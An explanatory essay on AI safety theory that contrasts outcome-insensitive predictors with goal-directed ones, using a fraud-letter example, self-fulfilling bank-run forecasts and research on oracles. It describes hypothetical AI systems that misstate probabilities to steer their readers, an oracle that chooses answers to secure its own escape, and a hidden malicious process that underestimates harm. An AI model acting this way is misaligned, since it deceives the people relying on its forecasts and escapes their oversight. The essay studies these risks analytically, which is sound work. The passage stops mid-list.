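# Predicting a Goal-Directed Agent and Being a Goal-Directed Predictor

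## Two reasons for the same output

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, a predictor is a system that estimates what is true or what comes next, and an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. People can ask a predictor about almost anything, including agents. An accurate prediction of what a manipulative agent would write will contain manipulative text, as would the agent's own output. The text alone may not show which kind of system produced it.

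Suppose investigators have seized three letters in which a con artist, posing as a solicitor, tells a retired teacher that a distant cousin has left her money and that she must pay a small fee before the estate can release it. They feed the letters to a machine, which prints a warm, slightly hurried fourth letter with a bank account number and a Friday deadline. The machine prints this letter because it is the one the con artist would most probably write next. A second machine receives the same three letters and prints an identical fourth. Its goal is to get the teacher to pay, and it prints the letter because doing so will achieve that goal.

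### The terms

A *predictor*, more exactly, takes some input and outputs probabilities for what is true or what comes next, or else a sample drawn from those probabilities. With the three letters as input, it might give a probability of 60 per cent to a fourth letter that sets a deadline. (All the figures in the letter example are invented.)

An *agent* selects its actions for the outcomes it expects from them. The con artist is an agent because he writes about the fee expecting to receive it. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues of a design for a predictor without goals, treats agency as a matter of degree. The degree depends on the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, which means that it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A machine that can only print letters has a narrow range of actions,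 but that range is enough for fraud by post.

The *target agent* is the agent whose behaviour the predictor has to predict, here the con artist. He has goals whether or not the predictor does.

*Conditioning* means taking some information as given and asking what is probable in light of it, written P(y | x) for the probability of y given x. The investigators condition on the three letters when they ask what will follow them, rather than what people generally write to retired teachers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text. On its account, typing a prompt fixes those words as having occurred, and the model returns a continuation from a world in which they did. Conditioning also affects what is probable about the past. In the paper's example, if someone digs up treasure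 in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. Similarly, the requests for an advance fee in the three letters are evidence about who has been writing them.

Bayes' rule turns such evidence into a number. Suppose that one in ten letters about unexpected inheritances is fraudulent, and that a request for a fee by bank transfer appears in 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones and 2 per cent of the genuine ones. Then

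P(fraud | fee) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.09 / 0.108 ≈ 0.83.

The 10 per cent is the prior probability, and the 83 per cent is the *posterior*, the probability after updating the prior on the data. The posterior depends only on the prior, the data and the assumptions about how each kind of author writes, so what anyone wants to happen to the teacher's money doesn't affect it. It can still be badly wrong if any of those inputs is bad.

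Training a predictor also requires a score. *Log loss* is the penalty for a prediction, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor gave 60 per cent to a deadline and the real fourth letter sets one, the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. Had it given 10 per cent, the loss would be 2.30, and at 1 per cent it would be 4.61, so confident mistakes cost the most. Now let p be the true probability of a deadline and q the probability the predictor reports. The expected loss is

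−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and this is lowest when q equals p. Shading the report in either direction makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, rely on one to reward a question-answering system for accuracy. The argument assumes that the report leaves p alone, which can fail when people read a prediction and act on it.

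Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier trained in this way is not goal-directed, whereas a classifier whose designers give one class double weight does have a preference. Doubling the weight on "the letter sets a deadline" moves the lowest expected loss to q = 2p / (1 + p), so a true probability of 0.6 produces a report of 0.75. This seems a rather thin sort of preference. The classifier leans toward one answer, but unlike the payment-seeking machine, it does not do so because of anything the answer will bring about.

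### Reporting a probability and printing a sample

A predictor that reports a probability outputs a number, such as 60 per cent for a letter with a deadline. A predictor that prints a sample outputs one of the possible letters, drawn at random according to their probabilities. Over a hundred runs, about sixty of the printed letters would set a deadline.

Language models combine the two steps. The model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), a program draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again with the longer text as its input. A letter of a few hundred words takes a few hundred draws, so any particular letter is very improbable, even the most likely one. If each of 300 words had a probability of one half, the whole letter would come up about once in 10⁹⁰ runs. The example stipulates that the two machines print exactly the same letter,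 which nobody should expect of real machines. But either sort of real machine may print a letter of this kind.

The form of the answer affects how it can be used later. "60 per cent" is a statement about the con artist, and nobody will mistake it for a solicitor's letter. The teacher would take the printed sample for a real one, because nothing in it shows that it is only a forecast. In the investigators' file, the sample is evidence of how the con artist writes. If someone posts it to the teacher, the same text is *steering content*, meaning text or actions that push people or events toward some agent's goal when someone reads them or carries them out.

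A numerical prediction can also be a means to a goal. Suppose the payment-seeking machine advises the investigators. It might report a 5 per cent probability of another letter so that they stop watching the bank account, which would make the prediction part of the fraud.

### Where the line falls

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "honestly predicting the behavior of agents and the consequences of actions" from being an agent that makes predictions, potentially dishonest ones, to influence outcomes.

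Both systems can understand consequences. The honest predictor of Bengio and colleagues models other agents' plans and deceptions, and it forecasts the effects of its own outputs once people release them. If asked whether the teacher will pay after receiving a letter with a deadline, it may answer 70 per cent, and for a letter without one, 40 per cent. It then has the knowledge a fraudster needs, but it is still only a predictor, because the difference between 70 and 40 plays no part in selecting its output. The payment-seeking machine has the same two numbers and includes the deadline because 70 is more than 40. If the con artist is a clumsy writer, an accurate predictor prints a clumsy letter and the payment-seeking machine prints a better one.

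Bengio and colleagues call outputs "honest" if they are calibrated (about 60 per cent of the statements given 60 per cent turn out true), fair and non-strategic. Non-strategic means that no preference about the effects of an answer shapes the answer. An honest predictor with poor data may still report 5 per cent for another letter and be mistaken. The payment-seeking machine in its advisory role also reports 5 per cent, and either report misleads the investigators, so the problem of the identical letters arises again with numbers.

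A predictor is *outcome-insensitive* if its choice of output does not depend on a preference about what that output causes. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested", and other authors call it "consequence-blind". A *goal-directed predictor* selects its outputs, at least in part, for what they will bring about. The definition includes "at least in part" because a system could predict accurately on nearly every question and distort its answers only on the few where doing so would serve its goal.

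The goal might be predictive accuracy itself, rather than money or power. Hubinger and colleagues require a pure predictor to be myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction available at that point and never gives a worse answer early on to make later answers easier. They add that a myopic predictor would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

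Present-day language models do not fit clearly into either category. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, but that developers can easily make it so through later training or the software they build around it. Bengio and colleagues are more worried about the initial training, in which learning to imitate human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. They also point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for outputs that human evaluators prefer. Unlike log loss on a fixed text, this method scores an output partly by its effect on a reader.

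What a given model is doing internally remains an empirical question. Hubinger and colleagues list several possibilities, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They explicitly assume a predictive model for most of their analysis.

### From oracles to predictors without goals

The distinction grew out of work on "oracles", AI systems whose only action is to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling such a system and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

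Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small model of the danger in 2017. Their oracle is an agent that maximises reward. It gets the most reward for escaping, and at least one of its possible answers leads to its release, so it gives such an answer. They chose these assumptions as a worst case, reasoning that a design that is safe against this oracle is safe against weaker ones too. One of their two remedies rewards the oracle only when nobody will read its answer. In both the problem and the remedy, the oracle is an agent from the start, like the payment-seeking machine locked in a room with a printer.

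Two works from 2019 examined whether trouble could arise without any wish to escape. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) considers a system whose only goal is to answer correctly, and which is asked to predict a share's price next week. Anyone who hears the answer will trade on it, so it helps determine the price. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, went further, starting with a system trained only to fill in missing parts of its data. He argued that it might begin to choose answers partly for their downstream effects once its outputs influenced its later inputs. He labelled the post brainstorming, and a commenter objected that the usual way of training neural networks would not encourage such behaviour.

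Language models then gave researchers a real system to think about. In 2022, a new account described such a model as a simulator and the people in its text as characters it simulates. The model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to the creatures that obey them. On this account, goals can belong to the characters, so a character can scheme even though the simulator doesn't prefer any outcome.

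Hubinger and colleagues asked in 2023 how people could use such a model safely, and pointed out that the choice of condition determines whose output the model predicts. They proposed having it predict humans, because if few humans could satisfy the condition, the most likely author of the output may be a malign AI.

In 2025, Bengio and others proposed the Scientist AI, a predictor designed to form no goals in the first place. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues added a formal argument that, under stated assumptions, training will seldom yield a dangerous predictor. They contrast this approach with the oracle tradition, which they describe as trying to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Their formal argument covers only misalignment in the predictor itself, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor.

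The teacher who receives the letter loses the same money whichever machine printed it. Does a predictor's lack of goals make its outputs safe? And how does the input affect their safety, given that the investigators got a con artist's letter by supplying three such letters?

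## How a system without goals predicts a system that has them

To predict the fourth letter, a predictor needs facts about the con artist, including what he wants and which bank he uses. It can condition on the fact that he wants the teacher's money, and make full use of it, without wanting anyone's money itself.

### The target's goal as an input

Suppose the con artist has drafted three letters. In letter A, he demands a $500 fee by Friday. Letter B is a friendly note to keep the correspondence going. In letter C, he asks for a scan of the teacher's passport. He thinks A has a 60 per cent chance of bringing in the fee, so he expects $300 from it. He expects $200 from B, through later letters, and $100 from C, by selling the scan.

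If he always took his best option he would send A. People are less consistent than that, so researchers commonly model the target as a noisy planner, who picks better options more often but does not always pick the best one. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which models the characters in simple animations, uses the standard formula:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value the target expects from the action).

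The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the predictor computes the exponential for each action and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. β sets how closely the target's choices follow his expectations. At β = 0 he picks at random, so each letter has a probability of one third. As β grows, nearly all the probability shifts to A.

With β = 0.01 per dollar, the exponentials are exp(3) ≈ 20.1, exp(2) ≈ 7.4 and exp(1) ≈ 2.7, which add up to about 30.2. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the first row below, and the other rows show the effect of changing one thing.

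| Situation | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The con artist comes to believe that A earns only $50 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| The bank starts blocking hurried transfers, and he has not heard | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Someone else reads the predictor's report | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

In the second row he has heard a rumour that the teacher's bank now blocks hurried transfers. He lowers his estimate of A's chance of success to 10 per cent, which makes A worth $50, and B becomes the most likely letter. The prediction changes even if the rumour is false, because he acts on what he believes. In the third row the bank does block the transfers, but he doesn't know it, so his choice doesn't change. The predictor needs his estimate of whether the teacher will pay in order to predict the letter, even if its own estimate is better. It uses its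 own estimate to predict the payment.

For the last row, suppose the report goes to the bank instead of the investigators. The investigators would have filed it, but the bank will close the con artist's account when it reads "0.67". The report now has much larger consequences, but the formula has no term for them. It contains only his expectations and his β, and neither has changed. If he finds out who is reading the report, his expectations may change, and the prediction should then change because they did. Varying a report's effects while holding the target fixed is also the basis of a test for real systems.

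So the calculation includes consequences as the target imagines them, but not the consequences of the predictor's own report. A predictor that is insensitive to outcomes in this sense can still contain information about them.

The formula is a simplification, but it has some theoretical support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites earlier work that derives a version of it as the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its options and can make only a limited effort to find out which are better. The paper also lists uses of the formula in explaining how people bet and which parts of an advert they look at. It mentions that the formula has trouble with irrelevant alternatives, a problem it connects with the economist Gérard Debreu's work of 1960. For example, if the con artist has two versions of letter A that differ only by a comma, the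 formula counts them as separate options, and their combined share rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

A more serious limit is that the formula accounts only for non-systematic departures from the best choice, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses it, notes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) similarly points out that the usual version covers slips in single actions rather than mistaken goals or plans. The formula therefore fits a con artist who sends the wrong draft on a bad day better than one whose whole scheme rests on a misunderstanding of how estates work. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the formula twice, once to the choice of an overall plan and once to its execution, each with its own β. These refinements change which facts about the target go into the prediction, but none adds a fact about who will read the prediction.

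### Working back from actions to goals

The investigators did not start out knowing what the con artist wanted. They had to infer it from letters, and the same formula works in reverse. Suppose there are two hypotheses, with equal prior probability. Under the first, the author wants the fee and values the letters at $300, $200 and $100, as before. Under the second, he deals in stolen identities and values them at $100, $200 and $300. Letter A then has probability 0.67 under the first hypothesis and 0.09 under the second. If A arrives, Bayes' rule gives

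P(wants the fee | A) = 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09) ≈ 0.88.

A second letter A raises this to about 0.98. If the first letter had been B, the probabilities would have stayed at one half each, because both sorts of criminal are equally likely to send it. To predict the next letter, the predictor averages over the hypotheses. After one letter A, the probability of another is 0.88 × 0.67 + 0.12 × 0.09, or about 0.60.

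This is quick with three drafts and two goals, but in general it takes a lot of computation, because the predictor has to work out what an agent with each candidate goal would do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces the computation by assuming that the target also plans only a little way ahead. Its program tracks a character in a maze of locked doors, keys and gems, and keeps several hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the character reaches the end of a hypothesised plan, the program runs a search to extend it, with a random limit on how far the search may go. It then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted what the character did.

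Limited search also lets the program infer a goal from a plan that cannot succeed. In one case, the character uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it needed to collect two other keys first. A short-sighted planner seeking the blue gem might do this, though a perfect one never would, and the program infers the right goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method beat an approach based on the noisy-planner formula, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

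All of this assumes that the target's actions are reliable evidence of its goals, but a target who knows that someone is watching can choose actions that mislead. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* describes how to choose a character's movements so that a viewer who reasons backwards from them will infer a particular goal, such as helping. A con artist who writes like a solicitor is doing much the same to the teacher. A predictor can include deception among its hypotheses, but each letter is then weaker evidence.

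The predictor can also mislead itself by treating its own output as evidence about the target, when an action is evidence about the target only if the target took it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes this error in a model that generates a series of actions and reads each one back as if the real agent had produced it. Suppose the machine starts from even odds and happens to print letter C. If it adds C to the file as though it had come in the post, it becomes 88 per cent confident that the author deals in identities, even though it drew C at random. It makes this error without having any goal. Following earlier work, the paper calls the error an auto-suggestive delusion. Its example for language models is a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper, then treats the guess as established in the text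 that follows.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Real letters may still not be enough to predict what their author will do next, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. An observer who assumed that the map was right would have to conclude that the drone wanted the pizza there. The two explanations may predict equally well while the drone flies the same route, but they predict different destinations once someone corrects the map.

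*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this kind of ignorance extends under generous assumptions. The paper assumes that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected value under its own causal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of each action in the environment where people have observed the agent. It also assumes that observers know what the agent values.

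The paper gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients of five equally common hidden types. Among familiar patients, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Doctors then consider using it for people on a second drug, which holds blood pressure at a fixed value. Only two of the five types have that blood pressure naturally, so there are no data on how the other three respond at it. The paper describes two causal models that agree on every observation so far but differ on the new patients. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of them and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. An AI with the first model would keep to treatment 1 and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0, but nobody could tell from the AI's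 record which model it had.

Sometimes the record does rule an action out. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this happens for changes that fix a variable at a known value, and the example shows the reasoning. Patients with the relevant blood pressure make up 40 per cent of the familiar population. Treatment 1 works for all of them, so it works for at least 40 per cent of the new patients, even if it fails for everybody else. Treatment 0 works for half of them, or 20 per cent of the population, and at best it also works for the unseen 60 per cent, for a total of 80 per cent. Since 40 is less than 80, the observer can't exclude treatment 0, and a similar comparison fails to exclude treatment 1. If 90 per cent of familiar patients had had that blood pressure, the unseen part would be only 10 per cent, and an advantage of more than 10 points would have been enough to exclude the other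 treatment.

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no action if observers know only that something about a variable will change, and not how. Relaxing their assumptions makes prediction harder. For example, an agent may pursue a proxy that merely correlates with health, and without some known link between the two, its past behaviour doesn't limit what it might do in the new setting. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows a related result, that one can build a model of the world that makes an agent's observed behaviour look sensible but differs from how the world works.

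The same problem arises with the con artist if all his victims so far have lived alone and the teacher moves in with her daughter, a lawyer. He may speed up the con or abandon it. A predictor will still output a probability, because it has a prior. If two accounts of him fit the old letters equally well, updating on those letters doesn't change their relative weights, so the forecast can be honest and still rest almost entirely on the prior.

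An agent is easier to predict when the predictor can see inside it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested this on MuZero, a game-playing system that explicitly searches through possible futures. The predictors got all of its next five actions right 40 per cent of the time without seeing its plans, and 87 per cent of the time when they could see them. The results were less clear-cut for agents that do not plan explicitly. Investigators rarely have this kind of access to a con artist, but developers may have it to an AI system.

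### Containing a model of a malicious agent

A predictor trained on enough fraudulent letters will contain a fairly detailed model of how fraudsters think. Bengio and colleagues claim that the predictor's posterior may contain models of malicious agents "without being one", because updating on data gives it no objective over the answers that people later release. Their framework treats the release of an answer as an intervention, something set from outside. The posterior can therefore forecast the effects of a release without those effects feeding back into the forecast.

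They add that if a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior's explanation of the data, people could find it by asking the predictor for its explanations. The predicted probability of harm would also rise. For example, a predictor that gives substantial weight to the con artist explanation will also give a high probability that the teacher loses her money, which the investigators would want to know.

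Even if these points about probabilities are right, one objection is that part of the predictor has to plan in order to predict a planner well. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) states that computing probabilities over an agent's goals requires simulating the plans it might follow to reach each one. The predictor can also need more skill than the people who wrote the data. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines text that gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer could multiply two known primes, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of internal search in a network that pushes boxes onto targets, although its designers had given it no explicit planner. That network learned from rewards for acting, so the finding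 doesn't show that predictors come to plan, but it makes it hard to insist that they couldn't. If the objection is right, a good enough predictor of con artists contains a working con artist's planner, even if we call it a "model".

The premise seems right, at least for predictors that are good enough. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a planner's result can serve different purposes. The program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contains a real planner, an ordinary search algorithm that finds routes to gems. The program uses the planner's result only to weight hypotheses about the character. It may find a route to the blue gem, but it never follows that route. In the letters example, the planner inside the predictor calculates that A earns the most, and the predictor uses this result to output "0.67 for A". The payment-seeking machine may run the same search, but it sends A because A earns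 the most.

A card game in Douglas and colleagues shows that predicting what winners did and choosing how to win can give different answers. A player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. A planner therefore starts with a diamond. If a predictor is trained on players who choose at random and then asked for a winner's first card, the right answer is a heart, with probability two thirds, because only a quarter of the players who start with a diamond go on to win, against half of those who start with a heart. The predictor's forecasts are correct, but anyone who plays by them will often start with a heart, the worse card.

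The difference can disappear with further training. Douglas and colleagues prove that if the model is repeatedly retrained on its own play, conditioned each time on winning, its play converges on the best policy. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond goes from one third to one half, then two thirds, then four fifths. In each round the model still predicts what a winner would do, but it now learns from its own earlier wins, so its outputs are selected for success.

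Training may not produce the predictor that the argument describes. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter argued that even an implausibly capable system would use its abilities only to predict text, and that text which took over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the sources would have written it. Another made the strong objection that this assumes the system turned out as its trainers intended. The first commenter's point also doesn't rule out the con artist's letter, which one of the sources would have written. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of the worry, that a malicious process might hide in the network's weights, give plausible explanations, and underestimate harm in a coordinated way when it mattered. They answer that the trained network would then be departing from the posterior, which the training objective penalises, and otherwise rely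 on their argument that training seldom yields a dangerous predictor. This answer fully defends the posterior, but the safety of any actual network still depends on an empirical claim about training.

Hubinger and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the predictor plans its own computation. A network has limited capacity, and one that plans how to allocate it may predict better than one that doesn't. It might work carefully on the con artist's motives and guess roughly at his punctuation. The planner's result then directs what the predictor does next, as well as providing evidence about the target. Hubinger and colleagues concede that such a predictor is an optimiser in some capacity, but they think developers might still be able to confine its aims to prediction. It can remain outcome-insensitive, provided that it plans only which calculations to run. However, it then contains a planner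 that directs its own behaviour, and the noisy-planner formula doesn't guarantee that the planner will only choose calculations.

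## Predictors that choose outputs for their effects

A planner inside a predictor might choose which prediction to announce as well as which calculations to run. Whether that makes the system a goal-directed predictor depends on how the planner chooses.

Let p be the probability that a predictor announces for some event, and let f(p) be the event's true probability after people hear p and react. A goal-directed predictor compares possible announcements at least partly by the outcomes each would cause through f, and makes the one that best serves its goal. An outcome-insensitive predictor may model f just as accurately, but uses it only to work out whether an announcement would be correct.

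### Accuracy as a goal and accuracy as a tool

A predictor's goal may be accuracy itself. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q, and let f(p) be the true probability once p is announced. A predictor that chooses p to maximize S(p, f(p)) can raise its score by describing the event more accurately or by making it easier to predict. Predictions that influence what they predict are usually called performative, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) calls the announcement with the highest expected score performatively optimal.

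An accuracy goal can also extend beyond the current question. In a post on the policies that training might give an oracle, Hudson and Treutlein (2023) consider an oracle that cares about its total score over all the questions it will ever answer. It would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximises total accuracy, or from as few questions as possible if it minimises total error. On a fixed set of historical questions, both policies would do as well as plain prediction.

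The payment-seeking machine has a different sort of goal, and it gave the investigators the false figure of 5 per cent to further that goal. Accuracy is useful to the machine because the investigators would soon ignore a source that was usually wrong, but it will give a false answer when that serves its goal better. People can also use a predictor to pursue their own goals, even if the predictor has none. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, notes that firms with enough influence can use predictive models to steer populations toward outcomes that are more profitable for the firms.

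A predictor with an accuracy goal will push events toward whichever outcome is easier to predict, so it might protect a bank in one town and ruin one in the next. The scoring rule can make it favour one outcome more consistently. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein and Hudson construct a strictly proper rule under which a correct forecast of p scores p², so a correct forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 and a correct forecast of 0.1 scores 0.01. If the forecast is the probability that a bank will fail, a predictor that maximises this score has a reason to want any bank to fail, even though its only given goal was accuracy.

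### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's probability that a local bank will fail this month. If the figure is 0.5 or less, customers leave their money in the bank and it fails with probability 0.1. If the figure is higher, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

Announcing 0.3 would be wrong, because customers would stay and the true probability would be 0.1. Announcing 0.8 would also be wrong, because the true probability would be 0.99. Only 0.1 and 0.99 are still correct after the newspaper prints them. Each is a *self-consistent prediction*, or fixed point, meaning that f(p) = p.

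The two predictions are equally correct, but they do not have the same expected log loss:

- at 0.1, −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.33
- at 0.99, −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06

A predictor that minimises its loss and accounts for the effect of its own forecast announces a 0.99 probability of the run, and the announcement causes the run. Anyone who checks the forecast afterwards will find no error, because the run did happen.

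A good record over many forecasts doesn't rule this out either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still satisfy guarantees such as multicalibration, a demanding form of calibration. So a forecaster can be well calibrated even if it caused many of the events it forecast.

Of two self-consistent predictions, the one further from one half always scores better under any strictly proper rule that treats both outcomes alike. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves this in two steps, which can be illustrated with log loss. A correct forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.67. If the true probability rises to 0.9 while the forecast stays at 0.6, the loss falls to 0.55, because the outcome that the forecast favoured has become more likely. Correcting the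 forecast to 0.9 then lowers the loss to 0.33.

In the newspaper example the predictor at least ends up telling the truth. That is an accident of how the customers behave, since they react only to whether the figure is above 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version in which they react gradually:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This example has self-consistent predictions at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and log loss is the same 0.33 at both 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is lowest, at about 0.25, when the predictor announces roughly 0.97, which makes the true probability of a run about 0.94. Overstating the danger adds panic and makes a run more likely, which lowers the loss by more than the small error raises it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring announcement is almost never self-consistent, unless it is a forecast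 of complete certainty.

Sometimes no correct announcement exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. Any prediction above 70 per cent therefore makes the true risk 20 per cent, and any other prediction leaves it at 90. A predictor that accounts for its own effect announces exactly 70 per cent, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the extra care. This prediction is wrong by 20 points, but every other would score worse, so the patient goes without the extra care and faces a 90 per cent risk of death.

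### Leaving one's own effect out of the choice

Hudson and Treutlein call an outcome-insensitive oracle *consequence-blind*, and Bengio and colleagues later gave the idea a formal version, consequence-invariance.

A consequence-blind predictor is easy to confuse with a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what would happen if its prediction had no influence, usually because nobody reads it. In the newspaper example, a counterfactual oracle would give 0.1, the probability that the bank fails if nobody reads the forecast. "Counterfactual" describes the world the oracle makes predictions about, whereas "consequence-blind" describes what goes into a predictor's choice of answer.

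An oracle can have either property without the other. An oracle that predicts the world of the drawer may still know that real customers will read its answer, and may misstate the 0.1 to influence them. Hudson and Treutlein compare this to a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may pick an answer for its effect on the friends.

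Conversely, a consequence-blind oracle may predict the actual world. It has an accurate model of the newspaper, the customers and the machine that supplies the forecast, but it doesn't recognize that machine as itself. To predict what will happen to the bank, it has to predict what the machine will announce, so it may model a copy of itself that models another copy, and so on, until the answers stop changing. The answers could settle at 0.1 or 0.99, but the lower loss at 0.99 would not affect which. Hudson and Treutlein suggest ending this regress by replacing the machine's announcement with a fixed prior or the output of a simpler oracle. They conclude that predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

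Self-consistent predictions can also return when there are two counterfactual oracles. Suppose two newspapers each have one, and customers withdraw their money if either paper prints a forecast above 0.5. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read its rival's. If one paper prints 0.99, customers will withdraw their money, so the other oracle's correct forecast is also 0.99. If both print 0.99, each has made the best possible prediction for a world in which its own forecast stays hidden, and the bank still collapses. Both printing 0.1 would be equally stable. If they start from other figures, each revises its forecast in response to the other's, and the revisions stop only at a self-consistent prediction.

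Asking each oracle to imagine that it doesn't exist would not help, because the other would still exist. Even a lone oracle might reason that, without it, people with an important question would build another. Hudson and Treutlein think an oracle has to imagine a world in which nobody can build oracles. They do not know how to train an oracle to do that, and such a world may be too different from ours for predictions about it to answer some questions people care about, such as which policies would delay advanced AI.

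### Why ordinary training might not produce one

Whether training pushes a predictor toward 0.99 depends on which changes in the score it can detect. When p changes slightly, S(p, f(p)) changes at the rate

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂q) × f′(p).

The left-hand term measures the gain from describing the event better, and the right-hand term measures the gain from changing it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, also by Treutlein and Hudson, shows that standard training on observed outcomes follows only the left-hand term. It takes each outcome as given and adjusts the forecast toward it. At the 0.9 prediction in the gradual bank run, the left-hand term is zero, so this training leaves the forecast unchanged. The right-hand term under the logarithmic score is ln 9 × 0.64, or about 1.4, so a method that followed both terms would push the forecast up.

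In the newspaper example, a predictor that repeatedly corrects itself against the latest outcomes will go from 0.3 to 0.1, or from 0.6 to 0.99. Its starting point, not the lower loss at 0.99, determines which self-consistent prediction it reaches.

An older post, *Predictors as Agents*, wrongly claimed that a system trained purely to predict would come to favour whichever self-consistent prediction was easiest to get right, and would therefore behave like an agent. The post now opens with a retraction, which gives the example of a model that makes prediction A 70 per cent of the time and prediction B 30 per cent of the time, where each comes true when the model makes it. The data will then contain A and B in the same proportions, which the model already matches. If B is easier to predict in detail, training will make the model describe B more accurately, but it will not make the model predict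 B more often.

This makes a goal-directed predictor less likely to appear by default. It provides little evidence about training methods that do respond to the right-hand term, or about how a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training.

### Routes to a goal-directed predictor

In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes describes how a predictor could come to choose outputs for their effects by mistake, without any incentive to do so. Suppose a system has to fill the blank in "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is [BLANK]", and its operators then feed it journal articles about whatever material it names. It gives a probability of 0.6 to "pyrite" and 0.05 to seeing a confusing article next. It then learns that answering "pyrite" reliably leads to a confusing article, so the probability of a confusing article can't be lower than the probability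 of "pyrite". The system could correctly raise the probability of a confusing article to 0.6, since the answer causes the article. Or it could lower the probability of "pyrite" to 0.05, which also removes the inconsistency but gets the direction of causation backwards. In that case it will probably answer "hematite", whose articles are clear, and it will have chosen that answer partly for its effects.

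A commenter replied that a model with a self-consistent probability distribution would not do this, and that sampling from that distribution would produce "pyrite" with the probability the model assigned to it. Byrnes agreed that the update is illogical, but he still expected a system that relies on heuristics and uncertain causal models to make it sometimes, as people do when they reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion. The mechanism seems plausible as an occasional fault. It would amount to a goal only if the faults consistently leaned in one direction, for example toward inputs that the system finds unsurprising, and Byrnes doesn't show that they would.

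Hudson's 2025 paper lists four other pathways:

1. The model searches over possible predictions, by design or because it learned to, and picks the one with the best expected score.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models. Developers may train a population of models and keep the ones with the best scores, or companies may drop the forecasters that lose money.
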